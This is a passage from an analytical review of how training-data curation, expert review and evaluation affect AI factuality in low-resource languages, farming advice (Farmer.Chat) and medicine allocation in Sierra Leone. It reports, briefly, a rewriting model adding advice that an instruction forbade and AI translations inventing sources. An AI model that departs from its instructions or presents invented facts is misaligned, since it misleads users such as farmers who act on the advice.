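Wikipedia editions with active editors can do more to catch and limit bad text. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* (2026), editors found that AI translations had swapped sources, added unsourced sentences and drawn whole paragraphs from unrelated material. Many came from people whom a non-profit, the Open Knowledge Association, paid to translate articles with language models. The article describes one draft, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, that cited a specific page of a book for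 the family's origins. An editor, Ilyas Lebleu, checked the page and found no mention of the family. Finding the error required checking the book, which a fluent translation gives readers little reason to do. Editors responded with new policies and restricted a number of the translators.

### Does cleaner text make a better model?

An audit improves a collection only if someone acts on the findings. The copy of mC4 that Katz and colleagues examined was still full of Hebrew and machine translation five years after Kreutzer and colleagues had warned about the collection. The obvious tool is a better language-identification program, but it can remove good text along with the bad. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied one to the worst parts of CCAligned, the median share of sentences in the right language rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter removed 77.5% of the good sentences. The Lingala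 text went from 8% correct to 80%, but shrank from about 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably too few to train anything useful.

In the best-controlled test of cleaning, Tatariya and colleagues used software to filter every Wikipedia edition except English. It deleted characters from scripts the language doesn't use and articles that duplicated or nearly duplicated others. This removed about 30% of articles. The check for exact duplicates alone removed almost 60% of the articles in Yorùbá, many of them containing only the word for "reference". In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 articles about different places had the same text. But more than a hundred languages with very little data had editions in the top quality group, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated moderators.

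The researchers then trained small models in 50 languages on the filtered and unfiltered text, and tested how well each could identify the topic of a passage. Filtering barely changed most scores. Models trained on random samples of the unfiltered text, cut to the same size as the filtered text, did substantially worse on average, so the filters had evidently removed the less useful articles. The score for Cebuano, whose edition was written almost entirely by bots, improved by 12%. The score for Acehnese, which had only 13,000 articles and lost more than half of them, fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers used the Acehnese text to adapt an existing multilingual model instead, filtering raised the score by 0.08. Losing poor text apparently does less harm to a model already trained on other languages than to one trained from scratch.

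These filters catch repetition and foreign scripts but miss fluent mistranslations in the right alphabet, which Tatariya and colleagues say are hard to deal with without human evaluation.

The Yiddish project offers the clearest before-and-after comparison for human curation. Katz and colleagues assembled a corpus of 915 million words from sources they had chosen and checked, including newspapers, two discussion forums and more than 12,000 scanned books from the Yiddish Book Center. They removed personal details and repeatedly inspected samples of the forum text. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on the corpus, with some English mixed in. On a new test of 5,287 sentence pairs from human translations, the model's score for translating into Yiddish rose from 59.6 to 75.3 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Its share of Hebrew-origin words rose from 1.6% to 4.7%, closer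 to the native writers' 6.2%.

The model's Yiddish did improve, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from curation, because the new corpus was both cleaner than mC4's Yiddish section and about three times as large. Katz and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of uncurated text, which would have separated the two effects.

A model that writes better Yiddish may still make as many false statements, and none of these experiments measured how often a model invented facts before and after its training text was cleaned. On a two-choice test of common sense, the new model scored 47.1% and the original scored 45.0%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The test was machine-translated because no native Yiddish test of general understanding existed, so the low scores could reflect bad questions as much as bad models.

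Even the translation scores need a human check. COMET scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with how many of the expected Hebrew-origin words a Yiddish translation contained, so a translation could score well and still sound foreign. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) reports similar gaps between automatic scores and native speakers' judgements of speech transcripts in Bambara, a mostly oral West African language. People who rely on automatic grading, such as those using AI judges to grade health answers in Rwanda, need to know how large that gap is in the language they work in.

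Human curators can also leave gaps. According to *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, the hand-made Lombard datasets were accurate but favoured western varieties and contained almost no eastern ones. A model trained on accurate text could therefore still handle an eastern speaker's Lombard badly.

### Giving the annotators AI tools

Speakers' time is scarce, so several projects have tried to use less of it. For Bambara, a speech-recognition model drafted transcripts and people corrected them. This took less time than before, and the corrections lowered the model's error rates, including on harder recordings. The improvement was in word recognition, not factual accuracy.

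The largest recent effort of this kind covered 13 locales, each a language as used in a particular country. Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues (2025), all of whom work at the data company Centific, describe in *Human + AI* how the company's annotators wrote more than 40,000 prompts containing fake personal details, such as passport and bank account numbers, to teach models to recognise and protect such details. The locales include widely spoken languages such as Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese and mainland Chinese, though the company calls most of the locales underrepresented. The shortage was of local knowledge, such as the format of a Norwegian identity number, and of examples that used it.

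The annotators had several tools:

- A generator suggested fake details in the correct local format, drawing on a bank of about two million.
- GPT-4o checked whether a prompt followed its instructions, such as being about travel or having a malicious purpose, and explained its verdict.
- Other software counted words and confirmed that the prompt was in the right language.
- A similarity check compared an annotator's three latest prompts and gave a warning if any two were too alike.

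Rajgarhia and colleagues tested the tools by giving the same mix of 100 tasks per locale to two groups of equal size, one with the tools and one without. The average time to write and review an acceptable prompt was about 43% lower in the group with the tools, and the reduction ranged from 15% to 70% depending on the locale.

This contrasts with the labelling experiment that Samu and colleagues describe, in which AI suggestions saved no time. One likely reason is that those labellers still had to decide whether each suggestion was right, whereas software can take over the task of looking up the format of a foreign licence plate. Samu and colleagues also mention an inspection tool that helped people find three to four times as many correct texts but did not significantly improve labelling accuracy.

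Rajgarhia and colleagues say that quality and variety also improved, but they give no figures for either. The time saving may not reflect better prompts, because the reviewers also saw GPT-4o's verdicts. Reviewers who trusted those verdicts would send fewer prompts back, which would lower the average time even if the prompts were no better. Planting some faulty prompts in both groups' queues would have distinguished faster work from laxer review. The company did not test whether training a model on the 40,000 prompts makes it better at protecting personal details, leaving that for later.

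## Farmer.Chat: agronomists write and verify farming facts

Centific left open whether its annotators' work would improve a model. The non-profit Digital Green has tested this for farming advice. It runs Farmer.Chat, a chatbot that takes farmers' questions by text, voice or photo. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) reported in *Farmer.Chat* that the service had handled more than 300,000 questions in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria. It retrieved its answers from material that experts had vetted, such as research papers, crop guidelines, videos and tables of banned products. Its makers counted over 75% of questions as successfully answered, though some of those answers may have been wrong.

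In a 2026 study by Singh and colleagues (led by a different Singh), agronomists corrected answers to real questions, software split the corrected answers into single facts, and developers trained models to recall those facts without looking anything up. One attraction is that Digital Green would save a lot of money if training could make GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, good enough. It costs about 15% as much to run as the older GPT-4.

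### From a farmer's question to a single fact

A rice grower in Bihar might ask how much urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, to put on her field and when. Many others have asked the same thing in different words, so software groups questions with similar meanings. About 20% of the question types account for 70% of the volume, and Digital Green prioritises these for review. It also selects questions that cover neglected topics, that the model answered with low confidence, or that earlier reviewers flagged. Starting with common questions makes sense with so few reviewers, but a rare question that the model answers confidently and wrongly could easily go unreviewed.

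The reviewer sees the grower's question and a language model's draft answer. She scores the draft from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and fit with local conditions. Then she marks what is wrong or missing and writes a corrected version, which Digital Green calls a Golden Answer. In this case, the Golden Answer is to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare to moist soil in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting.

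A language model next splits the answer into what Digital Green calls Golden Facts, each making one claim that someone could check separately:

- Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare of rice.
- Split the urea into two doses.
- Apply the first dose 21 days after transplanting.
- Apply the second dose 45 days after transplanting.
- Make sure the soil is moist before applying urea.

Splitting makes facts easier to check but can lose meaning. A model that retained the first item on this list but not the second would generate advice to apply the whole season's urea at once. Singh and colleagues want each fact to contain everything a farmer needs to act on it, as the earlier example of a 60 kg first dose at 21 days does. The five-item split, which comes from their own instructions to the model, does not meet that standard.

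Software then merges facts that differ only in wording, which shortens the list by about 15%. It also looks for conflicts, such as two different doses for the same crop and stage, and sends serious ones back to an expert. Because the conflict check only compares the facts with one another, it can't catch a wrong dose that appears once or everywhere. The study's 11,966 Golden Answers produced 110,723 facts about 60 crops, roughly nine per answer.

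Developers used 9,572 of the questions, with their facts, to fine-tune several models, and set aside 1,197 for the final test. A fine-tuned model answers a grower's question with a list of facts from memory. In a step Digital Green calls stitching, a second model rewrites the list as a friendly reply of 150 to 300 words, under instructions to keep every number and add no information. The average safety score given by an AI judge rose from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5 with the best of three stitching models.

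That score rewards safety precautions and referrals to local experts, but it doesn't measure whether the second model kept to the list. In a published example about brown planthopper, a rice pest, the reply ends by telling the farmer to consult an extension officer if the problem persists. That advice isn't in any of the six supplied facts. The addition is harmless, but it shows that the model doesn't always follow the instruction to add nothing.

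### Checks on the reviewers

The four reviewers have 5 to 10 years' experience as extension officers, agronomists at non-profits or trainers of lead farmers. If they shared the work equally, each corrected about 3,000 answers. Digital Green used several controls to keep their scoring consistent:

- Two reviewers independently scored 20% of the answers, chosen to cover the range of crops and topics. When they differed by more than one point on any scale, a senior agronomist decided.
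- Answers that the team had already scored made up 10% of the queue, to show whether standards were drifting.
- The team held regular sessions to compare scoring.
- Reviewers excluded responses that recommended banned pesticides or left out required safety instructions.

When two treatments were legitimate, such as an organic and a chemical one, the reviewers kept both. Their agreement was high on doses but lower on timing and choice of method, for which Singh and colleagues give no figure.

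These controls measure whether reviewers are consistent, not whether they are right, and about four in five answers had only one reviewer. None of the controls involved planting known errors in the drafts, so the share of errors that reviewers catch is unknown. This matters more here than in ordinary checking because an error that a reviewer misses becomes part of the ground truth. The model then trains on the error and is marked correct for repeating it.

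### What the scores measure

To test the models, Singh and colleagues built DG-Eval, which splits a model's reply into single facts. A language model then compares these with the Golden Facts for the same question. It compares meaning, so "three weeks" matches "21 days", but advice to apply urea after transplanting does not match if it gives no dose or date.

Recall is the share of the Golden Facts that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the reply's facts that appear among the Golden Facts. F1 combines the two:

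F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model's reply to our rice grower is to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare, split it into two doses, apply the first after 21 days and weed the field beforehand. The reply contains three of the five Golden Facts, so recall is 60%. Three of its four facts match, so precision is 75%, and F1 is about 67%.

Weeding before applying fertiliser is sound advice, but it lowers precision because the agronomist didn't mention it. If the model had instead told the grower to apply the second dose after 90 days, it would have contradicted the agronomist, yet all three scores would be the same. Precision falls by the same amount whether an unmatched fact is false, irrelevant, or true and useful.

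Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini on the agronomists' facts raised its recall from 26.2% to 50.3% and its F1 from 37.2% to 51.8%, but lowered its precision from 64.3% to 53.3%. The larger GPT-4o improved by a similar amount. Llama 3 8B hardly changed, with recall rising from 13.4% to 15.1%, because its answers still contained very few facts.

So the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini covers about twice as much of what an agronomist would say, but it may not hallucinate less. With nine Golden Facts per question, these percentages imply that the original model stated between three and four facts per reply, about 1.3 of them unmatched. The fine-tuned model stated between eight and nine, about 4 of them unmatched. This calculation is rough, and Singh and colleagues put the increase in facts per reply at only about 40%. Even on that figure, the number of unmatched facts would have risen by about 80%.

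Farmers lose nothing if most of the extra facts are like the weeding advice, but if even a modest share are like the 90-day dose, the fine-tuned model could be making more false statements per reply than before. An agronomist could settle this by counting how many of a few hundred unmatched facts are false, but the published results include no such count.

Singh and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation. That seems right for precautions. It is less convincing for doses, since a farmer may use a wrong figure but would know she still needed one if she were given none.

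It is also unclear how much farming the model learned. Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may partly have drawn out knowledge it already had, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42.1% recall without special training. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to give long, specific lists, which a better prompt might also have produced. Training on facts that were new to the model may even have encouraged guessing, as Kang and colleagues found with trivia.

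Two general-purpose measures fell after fine-tuning. FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68, and RAGAS, which checks them against retrieved documents, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Wikipedia is a poor source for fertiliser rates in Bihar, so the drop may mean that the new claims were too local to verify. Singh and colleagues accept that it could also mean the claims were less well supported.

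### Contradictions and preferences

The most direct evidence about false statements comes from a test on 200 pesticide questions, which checked whether a model's replies contradicted the Golden Facts. For example, a reply would contradict them if it advised mixing 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid into each litre of water when the verified dose is 0.5 ml. The contradiction rate was 1.4% for the fine-tuned model with stitching and 3.2% for the untrained models.

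Those percentages amount to about three contradictions for one system and six for the other. If the systems were equally prone to them, nine contradictions would split at least this unevenly about half the time. Doses more than double the recommended amount appeared at most twice in any condition. Singh and colleagues call the result preliminary. The method also finds only errors that a Golden Fact addresses, so it would miss a dose for an invented product.

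In a blind test, four agronomists compared replies from the original and the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini to 308 questions. They preferred the fine-tuned model's reply 203 times (65.9%), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, only one agronomist judged each pair of replies, and had to pick a winner even when the two were equally good. The choice also combined correctness, completeness, specificity, relevance and clarity, so an agronomist could reasonably prefer the fuller reply without noticing that one number in it was wrong.

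These judges may well have been the same four people who wrote the Golden Answers. If so, they were choosing between a model trained on their own advice and one that wasn't. The automatic scores have a similar weakness, because the model is trained on one team's answers and then compared with the same team's answers to other questions, many of them probably similar to the training questions. It can score higher by learning what this team tends to mention, such as moist soil. Reference answers from agronomists outside the project would show how much of the improvement came from knowing more about farming and how much from learning the team's habits.

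### Expert facts and synthetic facts

Because agronomists' time is scarce, Digital Green also used language models to generate synthetic training questions and answers. The models worked from the organisation's manuals and video transcripts, from web searches, and in some cases from only a prompt about a crop and region. An automatic check removed facts with low scores for reliability, completeness or usefulness. The developers then trained GPT-4o Mini on several mixtures of expert and synthetic examples.

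| Training examples | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| 12,000, all expert-curated | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| 42,000, mixed | 39.3% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| 62,000, mixed | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| 130,000, mixed | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |

*Effect of training data on GPT-4o Mini, from Singh and colleagues.*

Adding synthetic examples made the model worse at first. With 62,000 examples, its F1 was lower than with no farm training. With 130,000, its F1 recovered to slightly above that of the expert-only version. Singh and colleagues suspect that a moderate amount of synthetic data pulls the model away from the experts' answers but is too little to teach it reliable patterns. They may be right, but each mixture has only one result, so the dip could also come from a single poor training run.

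The 130,000-example version is arguably the most reassuring, because it is the only one that beat the untrained model on both recall and precision. Agronomists had corrected at most about a tenth of its examples, but they were still needed, since much of the synthetic data came from manuals and videos that people had already curated, and the test depended on the experts' answers. The dip makes the number of examples a poor target, yet Collis and colleagues report that Digital Green had defined its dataset's stages of maturity by size, with 10,000 to 20,000 pairs for basic quality on the main crops and 200,000 or more for specialised advice.

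A separate Indian project used only synthetic data. In *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Question Answering with Multilingual LLMs*, Kaur, Bhankhar and colleagues (2025) generated 60,130 question-answer pairs from a government encyclopedia and fine-tuned small Llama models on them. Human raters compared the models' answers with reference answers, and the factuality score rose from 32.6% to 55.3% in English, from 28.7% to 38.3% in Hindi and from 25.8% to 35.4% in Punjabi. This score measures correctness more directly than recall does, so it is better evidence that fine-tuning can reduce errors. The models still made many errors, especially in Hindi and Punjabi, where translating the question into English and the answer back worked better than training in the language itself.

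Kaur and colleagues also tried AI judges, whose factuality ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.23 to 0.49. One of their examples shows that the human ratings have problems too. The question was what causes round scales under coconut leaves that are yellowing on top. The model's answer was scale insects. The reference answer was a fungus and a beetle, *Necrobia rufipes*, so the expert marked the model's answer wrong, while the AI judge marked it partially correct. The model may have been right, because scale insects do cause these symptoms on coconut palms, and *Necrobia rufipes* is known mainly as a pest of dried coconut.

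### Vegetables and harvest timing

Singh and colleagues broke down the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini's results by crop and topic. Irrigation had the highest average F1, at 61.1%, followed by pest management at 56.2%. Vegetables averaged 47.1% and harvest timing 44.6%. The researchers suggest that vegetables scored lower because the category covers many different crops with less training data, and harvest timing because the right time depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

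The low averages for vegetables and harvest timing both come largely from the combination of the two, which scored 22.7%. Without it, vegetables average about 53%, the same as the overall figure, and harvest timing averages about 55%. The breakdown used 211 questions across 19 combinations, or about 11 each, so this score may rest on a dozen questions. A weakness there is still plausible, because "vegetables" includes crops as different as okra and cauliflower, and no single sentence can tell a farmer when to pick them all.

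### Training facts in or looking them up

The study didn't compare fine-tuning with retrieval, the method Farmer.Chat already used. Singh and colleagues favour fine-tuning where knowledge is stable and connections are poor, and retrieval where information changes often or users need to know its source. Pesticide advice seems better suited to retrieval, since they say approvals and pest resistance change within one to three years. If a regulator bans a product, an editor can delete its page from a knowledge base the same day, but a fine-tuned model may keep recommending the product until developers retrain it.

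*KrishokTech* (2026) describes a Bengali advisory system built around retrieval, so its maintainers can replace guidance without retraining the model. If a farmer asks which pesticide to spray without naming the crop, the system can ask for more detail. It can also refer some requests elsewhere instead of answering. A final stage removes any dose the evidence doesn't support. By contrast, the stitching model in Farmer.Chat's fine-tuned pipeline receives a list of facts from another model's memory, with no document to check them against.

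Digital Green nevertheless fine-tunes models such as GPT-4o Mini for Farmer.Chat, according to its *Cultivating the Future* (February 2026). By then, Farmer.Chat had over a million users in five countries.

The models in the study were already old when it appeared, and newer ones may need less help with ordinary agronomy. Collis and colleagues had agronomists in Kenya and India write reference answers to 114 questions and then rate several models' replies. The agronomists rated all the models highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. AI judges gave similar ratings on average, but their scores had only low to medium correlations with the agronomists'. The team struggled to write difficult questions with a single correct answer, because the answer often depends on what the farmer grew last season, what fertiliser she has already applied and what she can afford.

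Digital Green has joined a consortium that produces a larger benchmark, AI AgriBench. According to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, more than 20 agronomy professionals reviewed nearly a thousand question-answer pairs and kept 416, editing them where necessary. Three AI judges compare each system's replies with these answers. The consortium's director, Vikram Adve, says that the best models have a deep understanding of core agronomy. But the questions come from American university extension publications, which are plentiful and in English, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would answer questions from a district in Bihar where nobody has written the advice down.

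### What happens on farms

Digital Green also audits output. Loukides (June 2024) reported in *Generative AI for Farming* that staff manually reviewed 15% of usage logs. That is high coverage for a service of this size, but the article doesn't give the number of errors they found. Farmer.Chat has since passed 1.5 million questions, and 15% of those would be 225,000, which would take 7,500 hours to read at two minutes each. Digital Green does not appear to have published a more recent percentage.

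The most detailed evidence on farmers' behaviour is 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of 450 users in Kenya. Interviewers, who did not see the chatbot's replies, reminded farmers of their recent questions and asked what they had done as a result. Analysts then compared the farmers' accounts with the replies. Of all those surveyed, 66% said they had acted on an answer, and 49% described actions that at least partly matched the advice. A partial match could be loose, as with a farmer who bought the recommended chicken supplement but skipped the herbs and greens.

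In the same survey, 82% called the advice very trustworthy, and only eight people complained of inaccurate information. But farmers can report only the errors they notice, and the survey had no comparison group. Just over half of respondents had a university or similar education, so they may have been better able than most to spot a bad answer. One man said he checked recommendations with his local farm-supply shop before using them. Accuracy matters more because half of users act on the advice, and they would apply a wrong dose about as readily as a right one.

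The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) has been testing the service with users in India and Kenya. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports, ahead of the official results, that farmers trust the advice more when it agrees with their experience and with what other advisers have told them. Farmers who judge advice this way could catch some errors about familiar tasks, but they would have little to compare it with when it concerns a new pest or product.

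IFPRI researchers are also running a randomised trial, which Abate (2025) registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. It covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with a planned sample of 3,000. In half the villages, farmers get help installing Farmer.Chat and phrasing questions. In half of each group's villages, farmers also watch a motivational video, so the researchers can separate its effect from the app's. The trial runs until March 2027 and will compare farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and incomes. It should give the first good evidence of whether the service helps, but the registered outcomes don't include the accuracy of the answers. If yields don't rise, it may be hard to tell whether the advice was wrong or farmers couldn't find or afford what it recommended.

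## Rural supply chains: missing prices, stocks and local products

Farmers can follow good advice only if they can find and afford what it recommends. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan maize grower who speaks to a chat app in Kikuyu and sends it a photo of damaged leaves. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates crops across Africa, and recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford. An agronomist auditing that reply would probably approve it, because the diagnosis and treatment are both sound.

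Researchers in Nigeria had the same problem when they asked ChatGPT how cassava farmers should control weeds. Koo, in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, reports that the answers weren't technically inaccurate, but some were too generic and others called for materials that farmers might not be able to afford. The researchers used an early version of ChatGPT, but a newer model still has no information about a farmer's budget or what the nearest shop stocks unless somebody supplies it.

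Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by favouring cheap remedies. Loukides notes that Farmer.Chat emphasises local solutions such as compost, which costs less than commercial fertiliser. Such remedies don't solve every problem, though, and compost won't kill armyworm, for example.

### Facts that go out of date

To give the maize grower advice she can use, a system would need data on which products her local dealers stock, what they charge, and which ones the regulator has approved. A nurse has a similar problem if a system recommends treating a patient with a drug her clinic has run out of. Much of this information is in stock books and spreadsheets that chatbots cannot access.

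Information about local stocks and prices goes out of date much faster than agronomic advice. A fertiliser rate may hold for years, but a stock list is wrong as soon as the dealer sells out of a listed product, and the price may change with the next delivery. Pesticide approvals last longer, so a database of registered products, like the one Pezego-HITL uses in Ghana, can keep up with them, but it doesn't show whether any nearby shop sells a given product.

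*Agribot* (2025), which presents a question-answering system for Indian farmers, found that most questions about local matters such as weather and market prices were repeats. One checked answer on how to treat a common pest can serve everyone who asks, but stored answers are less useful for prices, because yesterday's price for onions may already be wrong.

Some services therefore get prices from external sources. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant that takes crop-price trends from an external feed. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot in the state of Maharashtra that tells farmers what market prices to expect and shows where its information comes from. These feeds appear to cover the prices farmers can get for their crops, so they don't help someone find out what a bottle of insecticide costs in her village.

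### Invented prices and wrong forecasts

Suppose the maize grower asks where she can buy a cheaper spray, and a language model with no price data generates the answer that a shop in Embu sells one for 450 shillings. This is a hallucination, because no record supports the shop or the price. Presenting a price from last month's list as today's price is also a hallucination. If the answer includes the list's date, the price may be out of date but isn't misleading.

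Suppose a statistical model forecasts that a clinic will need 240 packets of oral rehydration salts next quarter, and patients turn out to need 400. The forecast may be badly wrong because the clinic's records were patchy, but it isn't a hallucination, since it is an estimate and isn't presented as an established fact.

Scarce data can cause both errors, but the remedies differ. A chatbot can reply that it has no current price. Officials still need a forecast when records are poor, because they have to decide how many packets to load on the truck, so a forecasting model needs either better records or a method that works with poor ones.

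### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that the government of Sierra Leone now uses nationwide. Pregnant women and children under five receive free medicines from public clinics there. The National Medical Supplies Agency distributes these medicines once a quarter, mostly from donated stock. Before the new system, agency officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfulfilled. Part of the problem was poor distribution. In Tonkolili district in early 2022, 10% of the facilities that had previously run out were still short, while 22% of those with stock had more than they needed.

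Under the old method, clinics requested supplies based on their average use over three months, and officials used an Excel tool to divide the stock. Deadlines were so tight that the government often used outdated requests. District pharmacists then made large changes by hand because they thought the tool's estimates didn't reflect what clinics needed.

The new system relies on monthly reports that clinics enter in DHIS2, a health database used in most African countries. These had several gaps:

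- Systematic reporting began only in 2020, so the first forecasts had at most 37 months of data for each product at each clinic.
- Reporting varied enormously by product. Before the trial, records for oral rehydration salts were complete, but about 99% of those for erythromycin syrup, an antibiotic, were missing.
- The reports show what clinics dispensed, not what patients needed. A clinic with no stock records no use, however many people ask for the medicine.
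- Understaffed clinics are the least able to report, so, as the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Today explains, the gaps cluster where need is greatest.

Software removes suspicious records. If a clinic starts the month with 200 packets, receives 100 and dispenses 180, it should have 120 left. If it reports 150 and no adjustment explains the difference, the software discards the record. For training, it also drops entries where every figure is zero, the highest and lowest 5% of values, and periods when the clinic ran out. None of these rules involves a physical count of the clinic's stock, so they can't detect a wrong figure that happens to add up. Removing the highest values could also hide a real outbreak.

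The system then works out an allocation in four steps:

1. It trains one model for medicines and another for supplies such as gloves, each on data from all clinics together. If well-documented rural clinics use more malaria medicine in the rainy season, the model can expect the same of a rural clinic with few records.
2. It adds a rough estimate based on population, which matters most where records are thin. For example, if a clinic serves 4,000 people, 60% of them women and children, and average use is 0.1 packets per eligible person per quarter, the estimate is 240 packets. The population figures come from census data, satellite images and travel times.
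3. It trains the model again, giving more weight to clinics that are likely to run short, because forecasting errors matter most there.
4. It divides the national stock to make the expected unmet demand as small as possible. Unmet demand at a clinic is its demand minus its existing stock and its new allocation, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a system has 200 packets to share between two clinics. The first needs 300 and has 100, while the second needs 200 and has 250 according to its records. An even split would leave the first clinic 100 short, so the system sends it all 200. But if the records are wrong and the second clinic has none, it receives nothing and has to turn patients away.

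In a test on past data, this method left 98% less unmet demand than the Excel tool. That test used recorded consumption as a stand-in for demand, so the field trial is better evidence.

### The field trial

The government introduced the system in five of 16 districts, chosen at random, starting in June 2023. It first set aside supplies for the other 11 districts in the usual way, then used the system to divide the remainder among clinics in the five trial districts. Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities in the trial districts with 746 elsewhere. They weighted the comparison facilities so that their combined consumption before the trial followed the same trend as in the trial districts, then treated any later difference in consumption as the system's effect.

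The researchers measured consumption because nobody records the patients a clinic turns away. If demand is fixed, each extra packet that patients receive reduces unmet demand by one packet. This assumes that clinics don't give medicine to people who don't need it, and the researchers found no sign of that in the monthly data.

| Facilities | Change in consumption |
|---|---|
| All | +19% |
| Hospitals and larger health centres | +36% |
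| Smaller health posts | +10% (not significant) |
| Rural | +19% |
| Urban | +24% (not significant) |
| At least one earlier stockout | +32% |

*Estimated effects of the system, from Chung and colleagues. Rural facilities are those more than a quarter of a mile from a town.*

The overall increase is statistically significant, but its standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 34%. The true uncertainty may be wider, because there were only five trial districts and clinics in the same district share roads and managers. Consumption would also have risen if those districts had received an unusually large remainder, however well the system divided it. A second analysis, of the later nationwide rollout, makes that explanation less likely. It compared products allocated by the system with products the government allocated by existing methods, and found an increase of 18%.

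Penn Today presents the 32% figure as a gain for facilities serving poorer, more remote populations, but that group includes every facility that had run out of anything since 2020, about three-quarters of the sample. The smallest health posts showed no clear benefit.

A field visit suggested one reason. The researchers found a small health post closed for two days in a row, and residents said they often went to larger facilities instead. Dispensing records can show that a clinic gives out little medicine, but the researchers had to visit to learn that this one was closed. In *Behind the Paper*, the study's lead author explains that the team had been unsure whether to prioritise rural clinics or to keep larger facilities from running out, and that such visits helped it decide.

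The government extended the system to all public facilities from the third quarter of 2023, at a cost of $30 a month for the server. It made no allocation in the fourth quarter, because donors had sent too little stock. Deliveries can also fail after a good allocation. The charity Concern's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* (2026) lists poor roads, long distances, heavy rain and weak coordination as causes of delay.

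### What the officials changed

The agency's managers and district pharmaceutical managers reviewed the recommendations before finalizing them and could override any of them, for example if the data lagged behind events or if they wanted a larger reserve of some product. The web application kept the format of the old spreadsheet, so officials could work much as they had before, and the researchers held training sessions on how the tool worked.

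In practice, they changed little. On a scale where 0 means no difference between the recommended and actual allocations, the average difference ranged from 0.00 in Tonkolili to 0.11 in Pujehun. Chung and colleagues attribute the larger differences mostly to logistical and communication problems, so many of the changes may not have been corrections.

This makes it hard to judge the human review. Tonkolili's managers may have changed nothing because the recommendations were good, or because they didn't examine them closely. Review coverage was high, but the study didn't sort the overrides into improvements and mistakes, or test whether managers would notice a faulty recommendation.

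Chung and colleagues estimate that consumption rose by 37% where officials complied, and take this as a sign that following the system was generally beneficial. However, that figure comes from an effect of 0.115 standard deviations, almost identical to the 0.116 behind the main estimate of 19%. The percentages differ because the study converted standard deviations to percentages in different ways, so the higher figure isn't evidence that closer compliance produced better results or that overrides did any harm.

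### Who checks prices and stocks

There seems to be even less evidence about chatbots. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no audits of chatbot answers about prices or stocks, though one search could easily have missed an audit, especially an unpublished one.

The nearest substitute is a test of general farming questions. *KrishokChat* (2026) gave six models 350 real questions from Bengali-speaking farmers, with no documents to consult. Hallucination rates ranged from 2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 41% for a small model fine-tuned on Bengali farming advice. Llama's low rate is not impressive, because its answers shared almost no words with the reference answers. The results don't separate out questions about prices, but the fine-tuned model had also stopped declining questions or asking for more detail, which is a serious fault when the right answer depends on the farmer's town.

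People can collect local knowledge, at least when it changes slowly. Babu and Ramadugo describe in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* how staff at the Indian company Farm Vaidya recorded conversations in village after village and gathered more than 5,000 local terms missing from textbooks and datasets. Ramadugo runs the company, and the article gives no figures for how much the terms improved its answers. A local name for a pest will still be useful next year, but a price collected on the same trip might be out of date within a week. Farm Vaidya also limits its sources to verified university and government advisories, which should reduce errors in the doses it recommends, but these documents are unlikely to list what a village shop has in stock.

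Dealers have the most current information about stocks and prices, but they have a reason to slant it because, as Pethe points out, their sales depend on what they recommend. A chatbot that relied on dealers' reports might steer farmers towards the products dealers most wanted to sell, even if every price it gave was correct.

*Beyond the model* (Kpodo, 2026) argues that evaluations should cover real-world usefulness and trust as well as technical scores. *Bridging agronomic science and context specific farm-level advisory through generative AI* (Gakhar, Koo and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on AI advice for Indian rice growers, finds that one of the main gaps is between technical capability and proven benefit to farmers.

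Someone with no training in agronomy could run a basic test of whether advice is feasible. They could take a sample of replies that recommend a product, phone the nearest shops, and ask whether they have it and what it costs. They would have to call within a few days, because unless someone has recorded the price, it will soon be impossible to check the reply.

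## Rare diseases: expert-built databases and checked references

Very few people can check an AI system's diagnosis of a disease that most doctors have never seen. Kyra began losing muscle strength at nine and got a diagnosis, with an AI model's help, shortly before she turned 28. She has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, for which ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites a charity's count of only 60 published cases.

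### Few patients and patchy records

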